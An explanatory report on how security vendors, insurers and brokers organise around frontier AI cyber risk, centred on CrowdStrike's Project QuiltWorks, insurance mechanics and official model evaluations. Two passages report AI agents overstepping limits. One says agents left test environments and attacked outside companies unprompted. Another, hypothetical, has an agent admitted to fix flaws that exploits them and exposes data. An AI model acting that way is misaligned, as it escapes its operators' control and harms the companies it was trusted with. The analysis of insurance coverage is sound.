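# Industry Coalitions for Managing Frontier AI Security Risk: How Security Vendors, Insurers and Brokers Organise Them

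## Frontier AI risk and what vendors, insurers and brokers each do about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since April 2026 the strongest of these models have been able to find flaws in software and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Nearly every company depends on software, and an attacker, a researcher or the company's own staff can now find flaws in it faster than the company's engineers can repair them. Security vendors, which sell products and services to protect computer systems, have formed coalitions in response. One vendor, CrowdStrike, has brought insurers and insurance brokers into its coalition, Project QuiltWorks. What insurers and security vendors might want from each other depends on how each handles the risk today.

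Organisations were slow to repair software flaws before the new AI models arrived. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organisations took a median of 43 days to repair a flaw fully. In 2025 they fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, and by using stolen credentials in 13%. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Organisations can't always work that fast, because the software's maker may not have written a fix yet, and an untested fix can bring down the system it should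 protect.

Security veterans responded to April's news by pointing out that they already had a large backlog of unrepaired flaws. *After Mythos*, a post by Coalition, which sells cyber insurance and security monitoring together, agrees, but argues that the hard part was always turning a flaw into an attack that works reliably on a modern, patched system. That took a small number of specialists weeks or months. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview did this as well as finding flaws. If this holds up outside the laboratory, the 43 days matter more than they used to, because people who could never have written an exploit themselves can now use more of the backlog.

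### Three kinds of loss

Frontier AI security risk reaches companies by quite different routes, and insurers treat them differently.

Attackers can use the models. In early December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentioned recent, separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. The article does not name the models used, so it is unclear how much the newest ones helped the attackers.

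AI agents can also do damage without an attacker directing them. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that some of their agents had left controlled test environments and attacked outside companies without any person directing them. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that the incidents caused no reported damage.

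Another risk is the failure of a model that many companies rely on. The 2026 example is hypothetical. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM listed an outage at a critical AI provider among four AI losses that companies should plan for. Such an outage would produce claims under many policies at once, which insurers call accumulation risk.

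### What official tests have found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, instead of releasing it generally, gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model had a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a target to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

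AISI also ran the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The model got stuck on a second simulation, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in May, also in 3 of 10 attempts.

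In September OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on its own cyber capability scale. OpenAI takes this to mean that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided an outside check. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

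The results come with substantial caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human security team was watching, one important Windows protection was off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a human helper might well improve the models' performance. Zero Energy does not show how these models would fare against a competent team that notices the intrusion and responds.

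For insurers, the cost figures may matter as much as the success rates. Coalition argues that mid-sized manufacturers and regional hospitals have been fairly safe from skilled attackers because weeks of expert labour cost more than criminals could expect to extort. At a few hundred dollars per attempt, such attacks would become profitable once attackers can get a comparable model without its safeguards.

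### One policy, from application to claim

Take such a manufacturer, and suppose it wants $10 million of cyber cover for a year. (The figures in this example and the two that follow are invented.)

The risk manager of a company seeking cyber insurance fills in an application covering which systems the company runs, whether staff need a second factor to log in, how often it tests its backups and how quickly it installs patches. A broker, who advises the buyer, takes the application to several insurers and compares their offers. An underwriter at each insurer decides whether to accept the risk, on what terms and at what price. Sometimes the underwriter works for a managing general agent, a firm that issues policies on behalf of the insurers that carry the risk. Many underwriters also scan the applicant's internet-facing systems from outside and compare the results with the answers on the application.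 In Airmic's *Will Claude Mythos impact the coverage and cost of cyber insurance?* (2026), two executives of the broker WTW expect underwriters to press applicants harder on how quickly they patch and what they do when they cannot patch at once.

The premiums from similar clients together have to cover the losses the insurer expects from them, plus its costs and a margin. The insurer then passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Under a simple proportional arrangement, the reinsurer might take 40% of the premium and pay 40% of every claim, so a full $10 million loss would cost the insurer $6 million.

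Eight months later, ransomware stops the production line. The manufacturer notifies its insurer, usually with the broker's help, and forensic investigators work out how the attackers got in. Above the deductible, the insurer pays for investigation, recovery, legal advice and income lost while the line was stopped, and perhaps for the ransom. Lost income is commonly the largest part of a claim, according to Reuters. The insurer also checks the loss against the policy's conditions. Some policies limit or refuse payment if the company knew of a flaw and did not fix it, or failed to install a patch within a reasonable time.

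The security vendor, the insurer and the broker each have different information. The vendor has telemetry, the data that its software continuously collects from the manufacturer's machines. It can tell which computers still lack the patch and what happened on them in the hour of the attack, but it seldom learns what the stoppage cost or whether the insurer paid. The insurer has claims data, its records of what losses occurred across thousands of clients, why they occurred and how much they cost, but it may know very little about any one client's security between renewals. The broker can't see the manufacturer's network, but it knows the whole insurance programme, including the liability, crime and directors' policies that other insurers wrote, so it can spot a loss that would fall into a gap between two policies.

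Coalition says it has already joined two of these views. It scans its policyholders' systems continuously, collects log data from inside their networks where they agree, and uses claims to update its pricing within days. The post gives no loss figures to show how much better this works, and Coalition has an obvious interest in calling the annual questionnaire obsolete. But the questionnaire does have a real weakness, which is that it describes a company's security only on the day somebody filled it in.

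That weakness feeds adverse selection, in which the worst risks are the keenest buyers and the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. Say half of an insurer's applicants patch within days and will each cost it $20,000 a year on average, while the other half take months and will cost $80,000. An insurer that sees no difference must charge everyone at least $50,000. Some of the careful companies find this steep and leave, and the average cost of those who remain climbs towards $80,000. A competitor with telemetry can hurry the process along by offering the careful ones $25,000, which is what Coalition predicts will happen to insurers that stay with questionnaires. The Geneva Association, a research body of the insurance industry, found a hint of the same pattern in demand for AI cover. Firms that use generative AI heavily, or have already had a serious incident with it, tended to show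 more interest in insurance. (They may also just need it more.)

Moral hazard arises after the sale, when cover gives the buyer less reason to be careful. Suppose a weekend patching crew costs the manufacturer $30,000 a year and cuts its expected losses by $50,000. Without insurance, the crew is worth hiring. With full cover, the insurer gets the $50,000 benefit, and the manufacturer is $30,000 better off without the crew. If a coinsurance clause makes the manufacturer bear, say, 20% of any ransomware loss, the crew saves it only $10,000, still less than the crew costs. A failure-to-patch condition restores the reason to hire the crew by making the manufacturer bear the uninsured loss if it doesn't patch. But a company with a 43-day backlog may then discover after an attack that it had less cover than it thought.

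### Where cover stands

Policyholders are fairly well covered for attacks that use AI. WTW's executives wrote in June that cyber policies generally cover an attack whatever tools the attacker used, and that they saw no clear evidence of insurers seeking AI-specific exclusions. The problems are mostly with other kinds of policy and loss.

Many policies neither include nor exclude AI by name. Insurers call the resulting exposure silent cover, as opposed to affirmative cover, which names a risk and promises to pay for it. The law firm Fenwick sees a repeat of "silent cyber", when insurers found themselves exposed to hacking losses under policies that predated the problem. They responded with exclusions, then with endorsements and separate cyber products. Fenwick expects AI to follow the same path faster and less evenly. In a study co-written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, the Artificial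 Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) also reports the objection that such warnings are overblown and help to sell new policies.

ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts standard forms that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one of these forms, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another, CG 35 08, does the same for bodily injury and property damage under the part of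 the policy that covers finished products and completed work. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability across 49 states. A filing only makes it possible for an insurer to use an exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects insurers to adopt the exclusions soon but thinks the extent may not be known until policies are renewed.

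The broadest study of the filings so far is RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the research institute published on 16 September. Its researchers examined AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and the policy forms that insurers had filed with state regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a market in three camps:

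| Position on AI losses | Examples | What it means for a policyholder |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | ISO's optional forms; Berkley's exclusion for specialty lines, which reaches AI use, development, vendors, training and public statements | No cover for losses within the exclusion |
| Cover by name | Munich Re for faulty model performance; AXA XL for firms that build their own AI; Coalition for AI-related security failures and deepfake payment fraud | Cover within the stated definitions |
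| Silent | Most insurers | Possible cover, with a higher chance of a dispute |

An insurer can belong to different groups in different lines of business. RAND inferred the size of the silent group by elimination. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions. Of the 713 public generative AI incidents RAND examined, 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 60% concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Security vulnerabilities appear as one of six root causes. The rush to exclude AI from general liability is therefore weak evidence of whether an insurer would pay for a break-in.

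Affirmative AI cover remains small. Munich Re's policy for model errors pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That might be enough for a manufacturer, but it is very small compared with the liabilities that insurers foresee for the largest AI developers. Insurers that exclude AI leave claims unpaid and also lose influence over safety, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If they covered AI, they could reward safer practice with lower premiums and, in time, turn that practice into an industry standard.

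### AI agents and the definition of an attack

It can be hard to tell whether a cyber policy covers a loss caused by an AI agent. Most policies cover losses caused by a specific security event, typically unauthorised access to a computer system. Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an AI agent into its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one of them on its own initiative, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The harm resembles that of a breach, but there was no hacker and the company had let the agent in.

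Whether the insurer must pay then depends on whether the agent's access was "unauthorised". The company could argue that the agent had permission to repair the flaw but not to exploit it, so its access became unauthorised when it did. The insurer could answer that the agent was the company's own tool, using credentials the company had issued, and that the policy covers intrusions rather than bad delegation. Both readings are plausible under wording that nobody wrote with agents in mind. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance firm Armilla, told Reuters that cyber policies will certainly cover some agent losses, and that the hard cases are those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials.

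Insurers differ on whether cyber insurance covers losses caused by AI. QBE says that its cyber policies still respond when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, which would probably help the company in the example. It would be less help to a company whose agent made an expensive decision while working as designed. Jenny Soubra of Verisk expects that some insurers may class such a loss as outside cyber insurance altogether. The underlying reason is that AI can cause harm when nobody has compromised a system, according to a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. It is unclear whether other lines of insurance would cover these losses. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) finds that losses caused by agents do not fit neatly into cyber, professional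 liability, product liability or directors' cover.

A policy that explicitly covers AI can close the gap if its definitions fit the buyer's systems and risks. Bloomberg Law notes that some of these policies cover only a model the buyer has declared in advance, and only for its declared purpose. That restriction could exclude an agent that departs from its purpose, which is the risk the buyer fears. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the buyer cannot explain, and a strict reading of that exclusion might cover most frontier models.

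Insurers and policyholders need evidence of what happened to apply even a well-worded policy. Joani Green of S-RM warns, in Hinton's account of the AXA XL report, that traditional logs may not be enough to reconstruct an incident involving an agent. Investigators also need the prompts, the responses and a record of each tool the agent called, and many companies do not keep them. Without those records, neither side can show what the agent had permission to do or when it exceeded that permission.

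## Project QuiltWorks, a coalition led by one security vendor

CrowdStrike's main product is Falcon, software that runs on a customer's computers and reports their activity to CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike therefore has much of the evidence that underwriters lack when they price a policy and investigators lack after a loss. It has built Project QuiltWorks around Falcon. Insurers and brokers joined five weeks after the launch and remain a small part of the coalition.

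### From five partners to about sixty

CrowdStrike (2026) launched QuiltWorks on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The first members were OpenAI and four firms that advise large companies on security and help repair their systems: Accenture, EY, IBM Cybersecurity Services and Kroll. CrowdStrike said models from both OpenAI and Anthropic would power the project, but it did not list Anthropic as a member, and only OpenAI supplied a statement of support.

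On 5 May CrowdStrike (2026) added seven more consulting and IT firms, including KPMG, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services. Armadin, whose AI attacker continuously tests a client's defences, joined at the same time.

The insurance members arrived on 28 May, when CrowdStrike (2026) announced Coalition, Liberty Mutual, Lockton, Resilience and Marsh. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, called QuiltWorks the only framework that offers the technology to find flaws, the services to repair them and financial protection against them. (Palo Alto Networks leads a rival alliance, which has no insurers.)

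Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, joined CrowdStrike's project on 17 June. In August CrowdStrike brought in seven distributors and service firms that reach small businesses, including Pax8, Arrow Electronics and TD Synnex. Twelve technology companies joined at the end of the month, and on 10 September CrowdStrike added ten North American security and IT firms. In early November it announced fifteen European members, including Stoïk, a French cyber insurance firm.

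These dates show only roughly when a company began taking part. TechIntelPro's *Atos Joins CrowdStrike QuiltWorks to Advance AI Cybersecurity* (2026) carried Atos's announcement on 18 June, but CrowdStrike listed Atos among the companies joining in November.

By late November, CrowdStrike's web page for the project showed the logos of 61 partners, not counting the AI developers. Six of the 61 were insurance firms. CrowdStrike sorts the partners into tiers and describes what each contributes. The last column of the table below draws on members' statements and on how each kind of firm makes money.

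| Tier | Members | Contribution | Likely return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Models that search code and systems for flaws | Customers among companies defending their systems |
| Global systems integrators | 15, including Accenture, IBM and KPMG | Assessment, repair and reports to boards | Consulting and repair work |
| Cyber insurance and risk partners | Coalition, Liberty Mutual, Lockton, Marsh, Resilience, Stoïk | Estimates of financial exposure; insurance cover | Better information about clients; perhaps new clients |
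| Small-business and channel partners | 26, including Pax8, CDW and BT | Access to smaller companies and regional markets; repair work | Services to sell alongside Falcon |
| Technology alliance partners | 14, including AWS, Rubrik and Zscaler | Cloud infrastructure; data from their own products | Closer links to Falcon's customers |

CrowdStrike earns money from the product that all these partners use. It also sells its own version of the work, the Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service, as a renewable 12-month subscription. Customers can buy it with Falcon Flex dollars, which are credit for CrowdStrike's products.

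QuiltWorks reaches small companies through distributors and managed service providers, the firms that run IT for small businesses. Daniel Danielli, who runs CrowdStrike's partnerships with distributors, said in an interview that the distributors buy Flex credit in bulk and divide it among thousands of these providers (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike Expands QuiltWorks Frontier AI Initiative To SMB-Focused Partners*).

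The partners earn most of their share from services. Danielli told Channel Dive that, by the research firm Omdia's estimate, partners could sell slightly more than $7 of their own services over the years for each dollar a customer spends on CrowdStrike. This is an estimate of available work, not of what QuiltWorks members have earned, and it was quoted by the company that wants partners to sell its product. The members will also compete for some of this work. Channel Dive gives the example of Zip Security, which already sells managed security to small businesses and could lose customers to other firms in the coalition.

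Some members spoke openly about the commercial appeal. Satish Yadavalli of Wipro said security budgets were moving away from "more alerts" and towards cost-efficient action. Mike Allers of TD Synnex described a "repeatable new growth opportunity". Others talked about their clients' needs. Dave Burg of Kroll said over 90% of its clients had reported cyber incidents related to the use of AI. For OpenAI, QuiltWorks fitted in with Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for giving stronger models to defenders it trusts.

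### Who carries the risk

Liberty Mutual is the only plain insurer among the five members that joined in May. Lockton and Marsh are brokers.

Resilience works largely as a managing general agent. In a joint announcement with CrowdStrike (2025) and AWS, it said it offers cover through licensed agents, backed by "capacity partners", meaning insurers that agree to carry the risk. It also mentioned affiliated insurance companies, so the label doesn't fit perfectly. Coalition is probably best classed as a managing general agent with its own carrier. CrowdStrike (2022) called it an insurance company, which doesn't establish who bears the losses on a given policy. Stoïk also appears to be an agent, since Insurer Brain, an insurance reference site, lists outside capacity providers for it.

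Brokers can't commit an insurer's money, and managing general agents can do so only within limits their insurers set. Most of any extra cover that QuiltWorks produces for frontier AI security risk therefore has to come from Liberty Mutual or from the insurers that back Coalition, Resilience and Stoïk. CrowdStrike does not list these backing insurers as members.

Three of the five explained in May why they had joined. Tim MalcomVetter of Coalition said that QuiltWorks extends Coalition's existing mix of monitoring and insurance to frontier AI risk, so clients can act before an attack causes a loss. Lockton's Michelle Faylo said clients increasingly want a clearer view of their exposure and a way to reduce it. Jud Dressler of Resilience expected taking part to inform how Resilience analyses its clients' financial exposure.

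Liberty Mutual and Marsh supplied no statement for the May announcement, and Stoïk supplied none in November. They may have explained themselves elsewhere, but it is awkward that Liberty Mutual, the only plain insurer in the group, did not say what it hopes to gain or what it will offer. None of the three that spoke promised lower premiums or broader cover. Faylo came closest when she said that clients of Lockton, which is a broker rather than an insurer, would get "the financial protection to manage" frontier AI risk.

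Several of these firms had dealt with CrowdStrike long before QuiltWorks. Coalition agreed in 2022 to offer Falcon to its 160,000 policyholders. Stoïk built its monitoring and response service on CrowdStrike's technology, according to Global Security Mag's *Stoïk partners with Crowdstrike to launch "Stoïk MDR"*. So unless a firm is also doing something new, its place in the insurance tier may only be a new name for an existing sales relationship.

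### One client's path through the programme

The manufacturer in the earlier example wants $10 million of cyber cover. Its board has read about Claude Mythos Preview and asks whether the company is exposed, so the head of security requests a QuiltWorks assessment.

A partner firm starts by reviewing the manufacturer's security programme and how much repair work its staff can handle. Alspach reports that only partners in CrowdStrike's Engagement Licensing Program, or distributors with the right credentials, may do this. Under CrowdStrike's standard partner agreement, a firm licensed this way can run Falcon on the client's machines for the duration of the job. CrowdStrike approves the client, the number of machines and the length of time.

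The AI scan comes next. An ordinary scanner compares the software on a machine with a list of known flaws. A frontier model can also read the code that the manufacturer's own programmers wrote. It might find, for example, that a customer can see another customer's orders by changing one number in a web request. No public list contains that flaw, because it exists only in this company's ordering system. CrowdStrike applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology through tools built within and around Falcon, and the manufacturer doesn't get direct access to the models.

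The scan will probably find more flaws than anyone can repair this month, so somebody has to rank them. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A CVSS score alone doesn't account for where the flaw sits in a particular network. Suppose the scan finds a flaw rated 9.8 on a test machine connected to nothing important, and one rated 6.5 on the server engineers use to log in from home. An attacker who exploits the second flaw can reach the controls of the production line. QuiltWorks experts, who are experienced in attacking systems with the owner's permission, would rank that flaw first. CrowdStrike says they rank findings by exploitability, current attacker activity and effect on the business.

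A systems integrator might make the repair by rewriting the faulty code or installing a patch. If a patch would stop the production line, the integrator might instead block access to the vulnerable machine until the next maintenance shutdown. Michael Isensee of KPMG acknowledged when the firm joined that rapid repairs can be disruptive and have to "coexist with business realities". At the end, the board receives a report on what the experts found, what the manufacturer has fixed and what remains.

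CrowdStrike's description of the workflow ends with the board report and does not include sending the results to an insurer. The manufacturer could give the report to its broker, who could attach it to the insurance application. An underwriter would learn far more from it than from a questionnaire answer such as "we install critical patches within 30 days".

The report could also hurt the manufacturer. Suppose it lists 40 urgent flaws, and three remain open because the software's maker has not written a fix. If the manufacturer's policy has a condition on known, unrepaired flaws, those three could cost it part of a claim. The manufacturer did not know about them before the scan, but the report is proof that it now does. An insurer that wants clients to look hard for flaws should promise not to hold the findings against them while they make a reasonable effort at repair. CrowdStrike's May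 announcement contains no such promise from any of the insurance members.

### The data that the four insurance functions need

In May, CrowdStrike announced four functions for the insurance members: financial risk modelling, exposure prioritisation, underwriting confidence and a feedback loop that it calls coordinated risk mitigation. All four require some party to share data that it normally keeps private.

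Financial risk modelling turns a technical finding into an amount of money. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each year of using a certain flaw to stop the manufacturer's production line, and a stoppage would cost $6 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $6 million, or $120,000 a year, which the board can compare with the price of a repair. CrowdStrike is better placed to estimate the probability because it sees what attackers do, while an insurer that has paid for dozens of stoppages is better placed to estimate the loss from each one. To do the calculation, one party needs the scan results from CrowdStrike or the integrator, the client's revenue and downtime figures, and loss estimates drawn from the insurer's claims data.

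Resilience had an arrangement of this kind nine months before QuiltWorks existed. It takes in telemetry from a client's Falcon software and runs it through models built with data on cyber losses, so its claims data need not leave the company. This is good evidence that the first function is practical, but it does not show that Liberty Mutual or Coalition has a similar link, or that Resilience has changed anything since joining QuiltWorks.

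For exposure prioritisation, insurers would have to tell CrowdStrike which kinds of flaw had led to expensive claims, so that the experts ranking a client's findings could take this into account. The insurers might not need to reveal anything about individual clients. Even a table showing that flaws in remote-access equipment caused, say, a quarter of all ransomware losses would be useful. But CrowdStrike does not mention any input from insurers when it describes how its experts rank findings.

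In the announcement for the twelve technology companies, CrowdStrike (2026) named each company that supplies data and the product that receives it, Falcon Next-Gen SIEM, which collects and searches security records. It also described how its software filters and analyses the data as they arrive. It has given no comparable account for any of the insurance members.

Underwriting confidence is the function most likely to change how insurers work. CrowdStrike promises them "continuous visibility" of a client's exposure, whereas a questionnaire covers only one day a year. CrowdStrike would have to send the underwriter Falcon data, or a summary of it, throughout the policy period, with the client's permission. The earlier arrangement with Resilience is again the closest precedent. Resilience uses the telemetry to check that clients have set up Falcon properly, and it says qualifying joint customers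 can get better terms and simpler renewals, but it did not say which customers qualify or how much better the terms are.

A client asked to agree to such a feed would want to know what the insurer may do with it. Suppose the underwriter sees in the fourth month that a dangerous flaw has been open for six weeks. A helpful insurer would phone the client, but another might say nothing and raise the flaw after a claim. CrowdStrike's account of the function describes the benefit to the insurer and the client's path to "obtaining and maintaining" cover, but it sets no limits on how the insurer may use the data.

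The feedback loop requires the most from the insurers. After a claim, the insurer would tell CrowdStrike the cause, the cost and which security measures the client had in place. CrowdStrike would compare this with its telemetry from the same client to work out which warning signs came before the loss. It could then adjust its rankings for every other client, and the insurers could adjust their prices. Both sides would have to identify the client to match their records, so they would need its consent to share the details of a damaging incident. No public document shows an insurance member passing claims data to CrowdStrike.

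Resilience has at least compared the two kinds of data within its own business. It found Falcon "associated with the lowest rate of claims with incurred losses" among its clients. That is encouraging for CrowdStrike, but the announcement contained no figures. Companies that pay for Falcon may also employ more security staff and test their backups more often, so they might have had fewer losses with a competitor's product too.

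CrowdStrike's standard partner agreement would make some of this harder if it applied to insurers. A partner may process a customer's data only as the customer directs, and needs the customer's written consent to use the data for anything other than serving that customer. An insurer bound by this rule could use the manufacturer's telemetry to price the manufacturer's own policy, but would need permission to use it in a model that prices other companies' policies. Nothing CrowdStrike has published shows that the insurance members signed this agreement, or what they signed instead.

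### Terms that CrowdStrike has not published

CrowdStrike describes QuiltWorks as a "CrowdStrike-led industry coalition" but has published very little about what that leadership involves. Its web page for the project and its announcements to new members contain no charter, voting rules, admission criteria or agreement on sharing data with insurers. They also mention no premium credit for clients that complete the programme, no policy written specially for it, and no sum that any insurer has committed to covering frontier AI security risk. The members may have settled some of these points in private contracts.

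The closest thing to a public rulebook is the same standard partner agreement, which CrowdStrike wrote for firms that resell, install or connect to its products. The agreement gives CrowdStrike sole discretion to choose partners and change the rules, and a partner accepts any change by continuing to take part. Either side may leave on 90 days' notice, but CrowdStrike can end the relationship at once if it decides a partner has become a competitor. Partners need CrowdStrike's written consent before publishing the results of any evaluation of its products.

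That last rule would matter a great deal if it bound the insurance members. Liberty Mutual, for example, might compare its policyholders and find that QuiltWorks clients made as many claims as the others. Other insurers and their clients would want to know, but Liberty Mutual would probably need CrowdStrike's permission to tell them.

In practice, the members' common way of working comes from CrowdStrike's software and training. At the end of August, CrowdStrike introduced Falcon IQ, which offers more than 50 ready-made AI agents for assessing, ranking and repairing flaws. Smith (2026), in *CrowdStrike Expands Project QuiltWorks With Falcon IQ*, describes it as the QuiltWorks method turned into a product. Partners that adopt it will tend to work the same way without any committee agreeing on a standard.

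They can also customise the agents, which limits the uniformity. In November CrowdStrike added a "QuiltWorks Sales Pioneer" accreditation for partners that complete four of its existing sales accreditations. It certifies sales training, so clients and underwriters cannot use it to judge how well a partner repairs systems.

A method tied to one product has a drawback for insurers. As more of their policyholders run Falcon, a single failure could hit more of them at once, the way CrowdStrike's faulty update hit many Falcon users in July 2024.

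Clients can buy insurance from these members, but the offers CrowdStrike has made public are not specific to QuiltWorks. CrowdStrike's *Coalition Active Cyber Insurance*, a listing on its online marketplace, describes familiar cyber cover for ransom payments, stolen funds and lost income. CrowdStrike (2024) had also arranged for insurers, including Coalition and Resilience, to offer companies Falcon at preferred rates, which lowers the price of the software but not the premium. When CrowdStrike extended QuiltWorks to small businesses in August, it told them they would also get "financial protection" but named no insurer, policy or limit.

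### Forty-five million vulnerabilities

CrowdStrike announced the first results on 5 May, twelve days after the launch. A Fortune 100 client of EY had found nearly 45 million vulnerabilities within hours of using QuiltWorks. CrowdStrike said many had gone undetected for years and conceded that "not everything can be patched".

CrowdStrike did not define what it was counting. The figure cannot plausibly mean 45 million different published flaws, because researchers and software makers documented just over 48,000 of those worldwide in 2025, according to CrowdStrike's own page. The scan also looked for unpublished flaws, but the count most likely includes the same flaws repeatedly on different machines. A company with 100,000 computers and an average of 450 findings on each would reach 45 million.

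Findings counted this way vary enormously in importance. One update to a component that every computer uses could remove 100,000 findings overnight, while a flaw in the payment system that lets an attacker redirect the company's money would count as a single finding.

A flaw can cause a loss only if it is real, not a scanner's mistake, and an attacker can reach it, exploit it and get from there to something valuable. CrowdStrike hasn't said how many of the 45 million met these conditions, or how many the client repaired. Repairing 40 million of them would barely reduce the client's risk if the rest included the handful that led to its payment system, and repairing only that handful could remove most of the risk. A better scanner would raise the count without making the client safer.

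The figure can also be read more generously. A company that has overlooked serious flaws for years is better off knowing about them, and with this many findings it has a strong reason to rank them before repairing them, which QuiltWorks offers to do. The result is reasonable evidence that the scan finds problems, but little evidence that the client will lose less money.

The other early result has a similar limitation. Accenture built 27 AI agents on Falcon to automate tasks such as assessment, ranking and reporting, and CrowdStrike says these let Accenture serve thousands of clients, up from hundreds. If so, more companies can get help, but the number of clients doesn't measure how many break-ins the work prevents.

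Insurers could measure that better than anyone else in the coalition, because they know which clients suffered losses and how much they lost. But they would have to wait until they had enough claims to compare. Suppose 500 QuiltWorks clients buy cyber policies, and 2% of similar companies make a claim in a typical year. The insurers would expect 10 claims. Even if QuiltWorks had no effect, they would receive five or fewer about one year in fifteen, so a single year with five claims would not establish that QuiltWorks halves the risk. With 5,000 clients, they would expect 100 claims, and a fall to 50 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

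A company that volunteers for a QuiltWorks assessment probably already takes security more seriously than similar companies, so it might well have claimed less often without one. The fairest test of whether the assessment reduces claims would compare it with unassessed companies of the same size and industry that started with similar security. It may be years before any one insurer has enough QuiltWorks clients to do this, so the members would probably have to combine their claims records.

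## Coalitions of AI developers and security companies without insurers

CrowdStrike also belongs to coalitions that other companies lead, and several of its QuiltWorks partners have joined its competitors' programmes. These other coalitions give insurers no role of their own. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives its members access to restricted models, starting with Claude Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike's rival Palo Alto Networks runs an alliance of consulting firms and a separate programme for sharing flaws that are not yet public. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes guidance under the rules of OASIS, a standards body. The loosest arrangement is an open letter on cyber defence that OpenAI led in August 2026.

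| Arrangement | Convenor | Entry condition | What members receive | What members owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Selection by Anthropic; for later members, security requirements too | Restricted models and usage credits | Security controls; some sharing of lessons |
| Frontier AI Alliance | Palo Alto Networks | Not published | Clients for consulting and repair work | Staff who repair flaws and install Palo Alto's products |
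| Critical Defense Program | Palo Alto Networks | Not published | Early protection for shared customers; data on attacks | Early details of flaws |
| CoSAI | OASIS hosts it; sponsors govern it | Sponsorship for a board seat; a licence agreement to contribute | A say in what CoSAI publishes | Contributions under open licences |
| Open letter | OpenAI | Approval of the organisation's submission | A public listing by name | Nothing binding |

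### Project Glasswing and access to a restricted model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorganChase is the only bank among them, and none is an insurer. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to its model, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a comparable one.

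Members mainly receive use of the model. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits, after which members pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. A company that had the model read 200 million tokens of code and write 10 million tokens of findings would pay $6,250. Anthropic also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

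In return, Anthropic expected members to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able". The loose wording makes sense, because Apple could hardly tell Microsoft about a security flaw in the iPhone before fixing it, but it also lets members share very little.

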